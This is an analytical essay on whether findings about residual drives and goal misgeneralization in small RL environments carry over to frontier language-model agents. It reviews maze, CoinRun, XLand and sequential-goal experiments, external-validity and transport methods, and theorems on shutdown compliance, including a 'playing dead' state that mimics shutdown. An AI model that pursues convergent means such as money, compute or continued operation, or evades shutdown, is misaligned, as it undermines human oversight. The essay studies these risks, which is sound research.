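# Do findings about drives in small simulated environments carry over to frontier language-model agents?

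## The inference from small environments to language-model agents

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have long studied this in small environments, which are simulated worlds with simple rules and few kinds of object, and AI companies now apply it to language models that carry out long tasks on computers. In small environments, training can leave an agent pursuing things it has no use for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes where only opening chests earned reward and every chest took a key. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest,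 though it could use only half of them.

A key here is a *means*: something an agent acquires or preserves because it helps reach a goal. An *end* is something an agent pursues whether or not it helps with anything else. Surplus keys in a maze harm nobody. But money, computing power and continued operation are means too, and they are *convergent means*, which help with most of the goals an agent might have. If training can turn keys into an end, perhaps it can do the same with those, in far more capable systems. Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

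1. In a small environment, reinforcement learning produced an agent that seeks a means where it is useless or costly.
2. The agent does so because training made the means into an end, and not because it is confused about what the means is good for.
3. Whatever in the training caused this is also present when companies train language-model agents on long tasks.
4. The ways in which language-model agents differ (they have absorbed a great deal of text beforehand, people give them goals in words, and their tasks run much longer) don't cancel the effect.
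5. So reinforcement learning will make means into ends in frontier language-model agents, the most capable ones of the day.

The behaviour in the opening premise is a *residual drive*, a tendency to pursue a means when it is useless or costly for the current goal. Someone could accept that dozens of experiments have found residual drives in mazes and still reject the conclusion about frontier agents.

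### Agents, policies and goals

The usual formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the agent may be in, a set of actions, the probabilities of where each action leads from each state, a *reward* for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as one now. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, which here means one maze. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in every state.

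In this model the agent is just its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the discounted sum of rewards. This makes some actions more likely in some situations, without specifying what the agent should want. In situations that training didn't cover, the agent's behavior depends on how the policy happens to generalize.

A *goal-conditioned agent* has a policy that takes a goal as input along with the agent's observations. It should take a different route through the same maze when told to fetch the gem than when told to reach the exit. In *goal-diverse training*, the goal changes between episodes and the agent receives the current one. This training interests people who worry about convergent means because a means that helps with nearly every goal comes before reward in nearly every episode, and some argue that this leads the agent to pursue the means as an end.

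A language model is a neural network that developers first pretrain, meaning they train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. It becomes a *language-model agent* when developers let its output operate tools, such as a command line or a browser, and feed the results back to it as new text, over many steps. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, and an episode might be one programming task, with a reward if the finished program passes its tests.

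Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, show how a language-model agent can be described as a Markov decision process, the same formal model used for agents in small environments. The states are the network's internal representations of the text it has received and facts about the world that it can't see. The actions are tokens, and the policy is the language model itself. Using one model for both kinds of agent is convenient, but a Markov decision process can describe almost anything that acts, so the fit is weak evidence that the two behave alike.

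### Means, mistake and end

Watching an agent pick up a key doesn't reveal why it did so. The key may be a means of opening a locked chest around the corner, in which case the agent will leave keys alone once no locked chest remains. The agent may be making a mistake, acting as if another key would help when it already carries enough, in which case better information would stop it. Or the key may have become an end, in which case the agent will go on collecting keys even when it has the relevant facts and collecting hinders its goal.

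A residual drive is defined by behaviour alone, so it can come from a mistake as well as from an end. Which of these it comes from matters a lot for whether the drive carries over to frontier models, because they know far more than maze agents about what things are for. A drive that rests on a mistake should fade as agents become better informed, but one that comes from an end need not.

Langosco and colleagues drew a related distinction between agents that become incompetent in a new situation and agents that competently pursue a goal other than the one their trainers intended. The second failure is *goal misgeneralization*. Their formal test compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is trying to maximize some reward function and one in which it follows a rule with no goal. An agent counts as misgeneralizing if it earns little reward and its path is more probable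 under the first explanation. They could compute both probabilities in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably headed for the wrong cell and 0.07 for one that got stuck.

This test can't distinguish an agent that mistakenly treats every key as one it will need from an agent that seeks keys for their own sake, because both take the same path. Langosco and colleagues call what their agents learned a "behavioral objective", and they grant that other objectives might explain the same behaviour. For a small network that maps pixels to moves, it isn't even clear that any one of these objectives is the correct one. With a language-model agent, an experimenter can tell the agent that the spare keys open nothing, have it state as much, and see whether it collects them anyway. This test is imperfect too, since what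 a model writes about a key may not match what produces its next action, but it is better than the maze allows.

### What has to match

*External validity* concerns whether a finding holds beyond the cases studied, and other fields have worked on this question for much longer than AI research has. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for social scientists who run experiments, uses the standard definition: "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes." Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, list the same four as sources of bias when a study and its target differ. Here, the persons are agents, the settings are environments, the treatment is training, and the outcomes are measures of a drive.

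The most visible difference is between the agents themselves. A maze agent starts as a network with random weights and learns about keys only from mazes. A language model has already been trained on a vast number of documents that mention keys, locks, money and servers before it receives its first reward. The training also differs in what earns reward and in how many steps an episode takes. The settings differ too, since the maze contains two kinds of object, while a working computer contains files, passwords, other people's data and often a connection to the outside.

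The measures may be the hardest part to carry over. Surplus keys in a small environment are easy to count. The counterpart for a language-model agent might be a rented server that it keeps running after the job is done, and there is no obvious way to compare a wasted detour with an idle server. Measurement can also fail outright. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists missing tools, conflicting prompts and unwarranted refusals among the things that keep capable agents from showing what they can do. Any of these could also hide a drive.

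Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, a review for political scientists, add mechanisms and time to the list. Time matters here because the frontier agents people most want to predict are usually ones no one has built yet. They also warn that the items on the list interact. A result may hold when either the measure or the date changes, but fail when both do. Going from a maze to a frontier agent changes every item on the list at once.

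Findley and colleagues also distinguish between generalizability, which concerns inference from a sample to the population it came from, and *transportability*, which concerns inference to a different population. Maze agents are not a sample of language-model agents, so applying findings about them to language-model agents is a problem of transportability, which Findley and colleagues consider harder in general. Experimenters can deal with bias inside the small studies by assigning training conditions at random and repeating the training from many random starts. In Findley and colleagues' accounting, however, this leaves unchanged the bias from an unrepresentative sample and the bias from ill-matched variables.

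*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials on people who use AI, recommends reading a single study as informative about one specific configuration. Taken literally, that advice would rule out drawing conclusions about language-model agents from a study of a small simulated environment. Such conclusions require an assumption about what stays the same between the two.

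### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers like to list threats to the transfer of results and seldom state the assumptions that would license it. Their own treatment starts from a simple case. Experimenters run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of a given age respond alike in both cities, one can take the age-specific results from Los Angeles and average them using the ages found in New York:

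P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z)

Here y is the outcome, x is the treatment, and z is the characteristic that differs, such as age. The term do(x) means that the experimenter imposes x rather than finding units that already have it. The asterisk marks the target population. The chance of the outcome under the treatment in the target population is the average of the chances measured in the study for each type of unit, weighted by how common that type is in the target.

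Some invented numbers show how this would go for drives. Let x be reinforcement learning in which a means regularly precedes reward, y a residual drive, and z whether the agent knew beforehand what the object is for. Suppose a small experiment includes both kinds of agent. After training, the drive shows up in 40% of test episodes for agents without the knowledge and in 10% for agents with it. If nine in ten of the experiment's agents lacked the knowledge, the raw average is 0.37. But suppose that only 5% of the language-model agents of interest lack it. The prediction for them is

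0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.115

The prediction depends almost entirely on the assumption that a language-model agent with prior knowledge responds to training as a small agent with prior knowledge did. Doubling the 5% would raise the prediction only from 0.115 to 0.13. But if the true rate among knowledgeable language-model agents were 0.30 instead of 0.10, the correct prediction would have been 0.305.

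Pearl and Bareinboim show how this kind of assumption can fail. In their example, people's response to a treatment depends on age, but the results are sorted by language skill, which is correlated with age and doesn't itself affect the response. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill may differ in age and so respond differently, which means results sorted by skill won't transfer between the cities. Knowledge about keys could be a similar proxy. A researcher can build into a small agent the fact that keys open chests, and the agent might pass the same quiz as a language model. But the language model also knows about waste, theft and what people usually mean by a request. If this wider knowledge is what restrains the drive, agents with equal quiz scores may still behave differently.

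The formula also gives wrong results when the treatment changes z. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, z is a biological marker that a drug changes and that in turn affects a disease. Reinforcement learning likewise teaches an agent what keys do, so anyone applying the formula has to group agents by what they knew before that training began.

A more basic problem is that in experiments like the one with keys and chests, every agent starts from nothing, so there is no 0.10 to put into the formula. Statisticians call the missing condition *positivity*. According to Degtiar and Rose, it requires every type of unit in the target to have some chance of being in the study. Work on what to do when the condition fails is limited, according to *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024).

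With the invented numbers, a study of blank agents covers 5% of the target, and the other 95% could behave in any way, so the prediction lies between 0.02 and 0.97. Degtiar and Rose also rule out adjusting for a characteristic that completely separates the study from the target, as when all the trial sites are teaching hospitals and all the target sites are community clinics. Pretraining is such a characteristic. Reweighting blank agents cannot correct for it, so the only remedy is to put pretrained agents into the small environments and measure the missing number.

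### When the absence of a drive carries over

The transport formula assumes that similar agents respond alike. Gunter and colleagues looked at similar environments instead, and tried to determine by proof whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment will also not resist it in a slightly different one. They chose shutdown because almost any agent that seeks power has to keep running to hold it. In their model, they marked certain states as safe, such as those in which the agent has switched itself off, and assumed that the agent can't leave them. An agent that ends up in a safe state counts as not resisting.

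One proven result applies to agents that come close to the best possible score on a known reward function. Two environments count as close if every state in one has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same rewards and nearly the same consequences for each action. Suppose that in the original environment every policy within ε of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently close environment, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average.

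This holds only if no unsafe state closely resembles a safe one. Gunter and colleagues give a counterexample that adds a state almost identical to being switched off, except that the agent has a tiny probability of waking from it and collecting a little reward. This state replaces the true off state wherever the agent would have shut down. The environment has barely changed, but now no near-optimal agent ever truly shuts down. They call this "playing dead".

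Their other result concerns one fixed policy whose output changes smoothly with its input (its derivative must be bounded), which they take to hold for language models. Nobody needs to know a reward function, and the policy needn't be optimal. If the inputs or the consequences of actions shift slightly, the probability of reaching shutdown can't drop abruptly. For small enough changes, the drop per unit of change stays below

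1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)

where λ, a number below 1, reflects how long the agent lingers before it settles. Roughly, 1/(1 − λ) is the number of steps it takes. To put illustrative values in, with one safe state an agent that takes about 10 steps has a bound of 110, and one that takes about 100 steps has a bound of 10,100. The guarantee thus becomes very weak for long tasks, which are the ones at issue here.

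Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice, and that an agent that resists for a while and shuts down later still counts as safe. They also note that as models get better at telling a test from real use, their internal representations of the two move apart, so the environments no longer count as close. Besides, a change that looks small to a person may not be small for a language model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on these models, found that results often fail to hold when the same prompt is reworded. The studies it drew on for this finding date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be more consistent.

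The theorems give only limited support for the inference from mazes to frontier agents. The smooth-policy result keeps the agent fixed and varies only its environment. The result for near-optimal agents covers many policies, but only those that do well on a known reward, and Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't avoid the problem of goal misgeneralization.

The guarantee also covers only policies that comply with shutdown. A slight change can't suddenly make a compliant fixed policy resist, but it can suddenly make a resisting one comply. For example, if every action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in shutdown, the agent is certain to be shut down eventually. The theorems therefore give limited support for extending a finding that a drive is absent to nearby environments, but none for extending a finding that a drive is present, such as the one from the keys-and-chests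 agent, even to the same agent in a slightly different maze.

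## What the small-environment experiments found

The keys-and-chests maze gives a simple example of a residual drive. Langosco and colleagues adapted it from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, and took the idea from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. Walking over a key adds it to an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen, and opening a chest uses up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense for an agent to collect every key, since each one would open a chest. Only the test mazes, which held more keys than chests, could show whether an agent was pursuing chests or keys.

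### Surplus keys

The agent was a neural network that received the current picture of the maze and had no memory of earlier ones. The picture included the inventory, so the agent could always tell how many keys it held, and forgetting can't explain its detours. Langosco and colleagues trained it for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy through many small changes. Its average return was far lower in the test mazes than in training. The researchers describe the learned behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

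One behaviour complicates this description. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory, while chests stayed shut. It already held those keys, so it had no reason to do this even if it overestimated how many it would need or valued having keys for its own sake. The behaviour looks more like a learned tendency to approach anything shaped like a key, which almost always helped in training. That tendency is still a residual drive by the behavioural definition, but it's a rather primitive one, and it would be odd to expect it in a system that can tell an icon from an object.

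The experiment also doesn't show how strong the drive was. Langosco and colleagues report average returns, but not how many surplus keys the agent collected or how often it went after them. The penalty for collecting them may have been small. Training used a discount factor of 0.999, so a detour that delays a chest by 50 steps reduces that chest's value by about 5%. Every keys-and-chests agent trained where keys were scarce, so the experiment has no comparison group that could show whether scarcity caused the drive.

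Langosco and colleagues suggest that the network learned to pursue keys, even though only chests earn reward, because keys were the easier target. Keys appear more often than reward and are correlated with it in training. The paper connects this to a 2010 observation by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg that agents with limited experience or computation often score higher on the true goal when they train on a substitute reward. The usual analogy is with evolution, where animals that pursue food and mates leave more descendants than they would if they tried to calculate how to maximize descendants.

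On this view, a designer with a weak learner might do best to reward it for picking up keys. Nobody did so in the maze, so the view explains why key-seeking is a good policy for a limited agent but not how PPO arrived at it. It also suggests that the advantage depends on the agent's limits, since an agent that can work out how many keys it needs in each new maze gains little from a standing preference for them. If that were the whole explanation, residual drives should weaken as agents become more capable.

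### One agent, two apparent goals

Langosco and colleagues studied the internals of a different agent, trained on a game called CoinRun. The agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin always lay during training, and it mostly ignored coins that they placed elsewhere. The training algorithm, PPO, trains two outputs together, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's moves PPO reinforces.

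The critic had come to associate reward with the wall at the end of the level, while the actor had learned to move right. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases where the agent got that far.

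The CoinRun agent appears to have a different goal depending on whether one infers it from the critic or from the agent's movements. This matters for the claim that training turns means into ends, because the claim assumes that the agent has a definite end. Nobody ran the CoinRun test on the keys agent, so it is unknown whether its critic assigned value to a useless key.

### How much contrary experience is enough

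The agents that failed these tests had trained on 100,000 different levels. That variety taught them to get around new mazes, but no level separated the intended goal from its substitute. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents became far better at going to the coin. In another maze, the goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When the researchers varied its position within a region around that corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

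In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding experiment for keys. They rebuilt the world on a 13 by 13 grid where each cell had a 25% chance of being a wall. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. *Distinguishing* levels, in which collecting keys and opening chests call for different behaviour, had 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode lasted at most 128 steps and ended early once the agent had opened three chests. An agent could therefore collect surplus keys only while at least one chest it could have opened remained closed.

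Delay by itself reduced rewards only slightly here as well. With the same discount factor of 0.999, a chest opened on the last step was worth 88% as much as one opened on the first. The main risk of collecting too many keys was running out of steps.

The researchers trained agents with distinguishing levels making up none of the training levels, all of them, or a share between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. They measured each agent's return on distinguishing levels and the average number of keys it carried. Carrying more than three keys suggests that an agent puts too much weight on them, since distinguishing levels have at most three chests to open.

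With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents failed the test until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture. They scored well on ordinary levels throughout, and low scores on distinguishing levels went with larger stocks of keys. So these agents could find their way around and open chests, but they collected too many keys. Agents trained only on distinguishing levels had the opposite problem and did poorly where keys were scarce.

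Ten percent is a lot compared with the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun. In a third world, where a mouse-like agent had to reach cheese that usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The required share also depended on how conspicuous the substitute was. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once. When each was encoded once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at very small shares. Longer training helped a little. When training continued past the usual 200 million steps, agents in the dish world gradually stopped making the error at a share of 1 in 1,000, but at smaller shares they still made it after 1.5 billion steps.

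These results weaken the view that keys became an end in the original experiment merely because they always come before reward. If that were so, adding levels with surplus keys shouldn't remove the drive, since keys come before reward in those levels too. The added levels differ in that collecting every key sometimes left the agent worse off. The results don't show whether the original drive was a mistake or an end, because training of this kind would correct either.

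### Choosing levels by regret

There is a simple mathematical reason why rare levels fail to correct the error. Write V(π; θ) for the expected discounted reward of policy π in level θ. The *regret* of the policy in that level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Suppose that rewards are scaled so that every return lies between 0 and 1, and that distinguishing levels make up 1% of training. A policy that is perfect on ordinary levels but fails completely on distinguishing ones then falls short of the best average return by at most 0.01. Real training always stops a little short of the optimum, and if it stops within 0.01, the average score can't rule this policy out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof establishes that the faulty policy is compatible with a near-optimal average score, but not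 how likely training is to find it.

The alternative studied in the paper is to minimize worst-case regret over all possible mixtures of levels. This works as if a second program always picked the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that wastes time on keys would get more and more levels with surplus keys until it stopped wasting time on them.

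This provably works because the agent observes the whole level, so a single policy could in principle be optimal in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, and so on any mixture of levels it meets after training.

The guarantee holds only if the program can find or build the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them. If the reward mistakenly counted keys as a success, the agent would have no regret to correct. Similarly, a language-model agent's training would have to include tasks in which holding extra money or computing power is wasteful, and the scoring rule would have to give a lower score for that waste.

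Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods of selecting levels. The first, prioritized level replay, stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall or a key. In the main experiments, the edits never changed the number of keys or chests, so they could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn other levels into distinguishing levels.

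Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. For a benchmark case, the team computed this return exactly by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. With the exact value, ACCEL produced agents that handled surplus keys at every positive share the team tested, down to 1 level in 100,000, which is four orders of magnitude less than ordinary training needed.

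The result reversed in the keys world when ACCEL used the practical estimate of regret, which treats the highest return from any earlier attempt at a level as the best possible return. Agents seldom get a high return by luck in levels with only three chests, so the estimated best return was too low, and so was the estimated regret. ACCEL therefore selected the wrong levels and did worse than ordinary training. In the two cheese worlds, where agents more often reach the best possible return by luck, methods using the practical estimate generally beat ordinary training.

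Choosing levels where the agent scores badly, instead of those with high regret, doesn't work either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner-cheese world, the cheese was typically unreachable in around 80% of the stored levels, and agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

In another variant, ACCEL's edits could switch a level between scarce and plentiful keys. Agents then generalized correctly even when the original supply contained no distinguishing levels. But someone had to know that the ratio of keys to chests was worth changing. That is easy to guess in a maze with two kinds of object, but it is much less clear who would list the features worth changing for an agent with a bank account and a command line.

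### Worlds in which the goal changes

The keys-and-chests experiments always had the same goal, opening chests, so they can't show what happens when the goal varies and the means stays useful, which is the case people worry about most. The goal varies in XLand, a simulated universe of games built at the AI company DeepMind. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program assembles each XLand task from a world and a set of goals.

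The world is a walled three-dimensional landscape made of tiles. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, and up to three players. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds. Each task gives every player its own goal, and these goals may conflict.

Goals consist of simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere, standing on a certain floor, holding an object or seeing an opponent, and the negations of these. A goal can list several options, each made up of conditions that must hold together. If φ_ij(s) is 1 when condition j of option i holds in state s, and 0 otherwise, the reward at that moment is

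r(s) = max_i min_j φ_ij(s)

In XLand, a player earns a reward of 1 for each step in which every condition in at least one of its goal's options holds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes of play. The agent receives its own goal along with its view of the world, but not the other players' goals. This setup makes XLand a clear case of goal-diverse training.

Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents on tasks that kept changing in response to the agents' performance, and each generation started by imitating the previous one. Plain reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks had not been enough to produce the agent they highlight, which had played 700,000 games. This agent earned at least some reward in every evaluation level that humans could solve. It also played versions of hide and seek and capture the flag well, though it had not seen those games in training. On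 tasks where an agent starting from scratch tended to fail completely, its performance often rose sharply after 100 million more training steps, which took about half an hour of computing.

An agent can learn to follow goals it has never been given before. Its described behaviour suggests that it may also pick up drives that persist across goals. Stooke and colleagues observed habits that were useful in general "rather than optimal for any specific task". The agent would seek out another player to find out what that player was doing, whatever its own goal was. It would also tag a player who was holding an object relevant to its goal, regardless of what that player intended to do with the object.

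Information about other players is a good candidate for a convergent means, something useful for many different goals. An agent that gathers it whatever its goal may have a residual drive, but the information may also serve the goal, since opponents can interfere and knowing where they are is seldom worthless. A convincing test would count how often the agent still looks for the other player in games where that player can't affect the result.

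The other reason is that XLand's goals can directly reward seeing an opponent, which is the seeker's entire goal in hide and seek. An agent that keeps looking for other players might have learned to do so in episodes where seeing them was the goal. The same applies to holding objects, which is a step towards the goal in some games and the goal itself in others. Keys in the maze never earned reward, so the maze is a cleaner test, though a much simpler one.

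### Former goals that persist

If agents keep pursuing what used to earn reward, some apparent drives to pursue means to an end could be left over from earlier rewards. Brown and Young (2026) studied such leftover drives systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each maze was 8 by 8 cells and contained a goal object, such as a red cross, with one of three colours and one of four shapes, so there were 12 possible goals. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each step that didn't reach it gave a reward of −0.1.

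The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on a second goal, using the eight red and black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, which made 108 with the original 12. Another 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that had no effect on reward, bringing the total to 298.

For the test, Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They added one new colour and two new shapes, for 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes per pair. They then asked whether each agent's choices fitted a simple ranking. Every object gets a score s, and the chance that the agent picks A over B is

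P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This scoring method is essentially the Elo system for rating chess players. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's object pairs correctly predicted its preference in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, averaged over all 298 agents and excluding near-ties. Training did not require this consistency, so the agents could have behaved erratically when faced with two objects.

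The consistent ranking shows that the agent's tendencies are stable enough to measure, but it leaves open whether they are goals in any richer sense. A network that responds strongly to crosses, moderately to diamonds and weakly to the colour black would produce the same kind of ranking even if its responses were only reflexes.

Brown and Young then compared the rankings with the agents' training histories. Shape mattered more than colour. Crosses attracted agents most strongly, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. Agents trained on two goals in sequence were still attracted to features of the first after training on the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the cross. This was generally true of the two-stage agents, whether or not their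 two goals shared a feature.

An earlier preference could also prevent a new one from forming. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly but acquired only a weak preference for crosses, because it could already reach the new goal by going for red. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

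Agents typically left most objects alone, but those trained on more features pursued more objects. This is the finding most relevant to the debate about goal-diverse training. A single goal has two features, while two goals have up to four. The two-feature group includes agents that trained for only one stage, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of varied goals from that of longer training. It is still some evidence that more varied goals make an agent pursue more things.

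### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. It represents the agent by a list of ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object with features φ has value

v = φ · S w

where S is a matrix, the same for all agents, that captures how readily the network learns each feature and how far learning about one spills over to others. The modelled chance of reaching a lone goal is p = 1 / (1 + e^−v). A training stage is simulated by adjusting w in small steps to increase p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness, and τ sets how imperfect the agent remains.

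Each step moves w in the direction Sᵀφ_g, where φ_g stands for the features of the current goal, by an amount proportional to

(1 − τv) · p · (1 − p)

The adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, that value is 1.43, and the agent has about an 81% chance of going for its goal.

This accounts for both effects. Once training moves from a blue diamond to a red cross, the steps no longer follow the diamond's features, so blue keeps its value except for some loss through spillover. If red is already valuable when training on a red cross begins, v starts close to 1/τ, so the steps are small and the cross gains little value.

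Suppose w starts at zero and the agent trains on a red cross until w stops changing. Under the fitted matrix, the red cross then has a value of 1.43, a blue cross 0.90 and a red ring 0.35. In a maze with the blue cross and the red ring, the model predicts that the agent reaches the cross first about 50% of the time, the ring first 29% of the time, and neither 21%.

Brown and Young scored the model's predictions by their divergence from the observed choices, where zero is a perfect match. The model scored 0.153 on training histories it had not been fitted to, against 0.368 for assigning every outcome the same chance. A version that used only the most recent goal scored 0.207, so the earlier stage clearly matters. A version that used both goals but not their order scored 0.155, almost as well as the full model, so the order effects, though real, explain little over the whole set of agents.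 When Brown and Young fitted the model only to one-stage agents, it still predicted two-stage agents much better than chance, at 0.185 against 0.378.

Each of the 298 agents trained from a single random start, and all used PPO and the same kind of image-processing network. The preference for shape over colour reflects that kind of network, and other kinds may differ. The larger limitation for this question is that every object in the study was a goal rewarded directly, never a means to another goal. An agent that still seeks a blue diamond after further training is pursuing an old goal that the training failed to erase. The agents also received no statement of their current goal, so one that headed for the old object was not disregarding an instruction.

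In both the keys agent and the two-stage agents, a tendency that had once been useful survived because nothing in later training worked against it. Picking up every key carried no penalty in mazes where keys were scarce, and neither did going for blue once blue diamonds had disappeared from training. When surplus keys became common enough to matter, the tendency to collect them went away. This explanation is weaker than the claim that training turns means into ends, since it predicts residual drives mainly where training doesn't penalize them.

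A direct test of the stronger claim would have to vary the goal, include a means that never earns reward itself, and then make that means useless. None of these four experiments does all three.

| Experiment | Did the goal vary? | Did it isolate a means? | Did it test the means where useless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues | No | Yes, keys earned no reward | Yes, with twice as many keys as chests, but without counting surplus keys |
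| Keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | No | Yes, keys earned no reward | Yes, with 10 keys for 3 chests and a measure of keys carried |
| XLand, Stooke and colleagues | Yes, between games, and the agent received its goal | No, seeing and holding could be goals themselves | Unclear, since seeking out other players may have been useful |
| Coloured shapes, Brown and Young | Only between training stages, and the agent received no statement of it | No, every object was a rewarded end | No, the test concerned former goals |

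## When training on many goals creates a drive and when it prevents one

Training an agent on many goals could strengthen a drive or prevent one. If money helps with nearly every errand an agent runs, but each particular errand comes up rarely, training reinforces getting money more often than almost anything else the agent does. *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research of the motives that training might select for, argues more generally that widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced in more circumstances.

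But the agent also receives its current errand, and some errands don't require money. An agent that checks the errand first can skip a pointless trip to the bank, so training on varied errands should teach it to check. The philosopher David Thorstad's view in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is closer to this. He argues that wrong generalizations become rarer as systems grow more capable and encounter a broader range of environments, and that a language model is unlikely to repeat the keys-and-chests agent's mistake.

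Each prediction could be right for different means. Which one applies depends mostly on how often the means is useless and how much the agent must give up to get it.

### The pressure to check

Suppose a means helps with a fraction p of the goals in training. It is worth b when it helps, and getting it costs c whether it helps or not. An agent that always takes the means earns, on average,

pb − c

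and an agent that takes it only when it is useful earns

p(b − c)

The difference, (1 − p)c, is the gain from checking whether the means serves the current goal. It is the only thing in this simple model that pushes training towards agents that check.

To use some invented numbers, let p = 0.9, b = 1 and c = 0.1. Always taking the means yields 0.80 and taking it selectively yields 0.81, so the gain from checking is 0.01. An agent that never takes the means earns nothing, so learning to take it at all is worth 0.80. The reward favours acquiring the means eighty times as strongly as it favours being selective about it. Other values of p and c, with b still at 1, give very different results:

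| Share of goals it helps with (p) | Cost (c) | Always take it | Take it only when useful | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The gain from checking doesn't depend on the value b, so a more valuable means gives an agent more reason to get it but no more reason to be selective. The gain doesn't depend on the number of goals either. A thousand goals that all require money leave p at 1 and give the agent no reason to check, while ten goals of which five have no use for money lower p to 0.5. Training on many goals therefore works against a drive only if getting the means is wasteful for some of those goals and the waste lowers the reward. Drives toward convergent means are the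 hardest to prevent, because a means is convergent when p is high.

Checking may also take extra steps or computation. If this lowers the agent's return by k, checking is worthwhile only if (1 − p)c is greater than k. In the first row of the table, a check with k = 0.02 loses more than it gains, so even perfect training would produce an agent that always takes the means.

The keys-and-chests experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues roughly fit this picture. The share of levels with surplus keys corresponds to 1 − p, and under ordinary training, agents stopped collecting too many keys only when that share reached about 10%.

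The model leaves out a good deal, including limits on network capacity. A small network may not have room for a check that adds 0.01 to its score, whereas a large one that already represents what each goal requires might need almost no extra capacity to add it.

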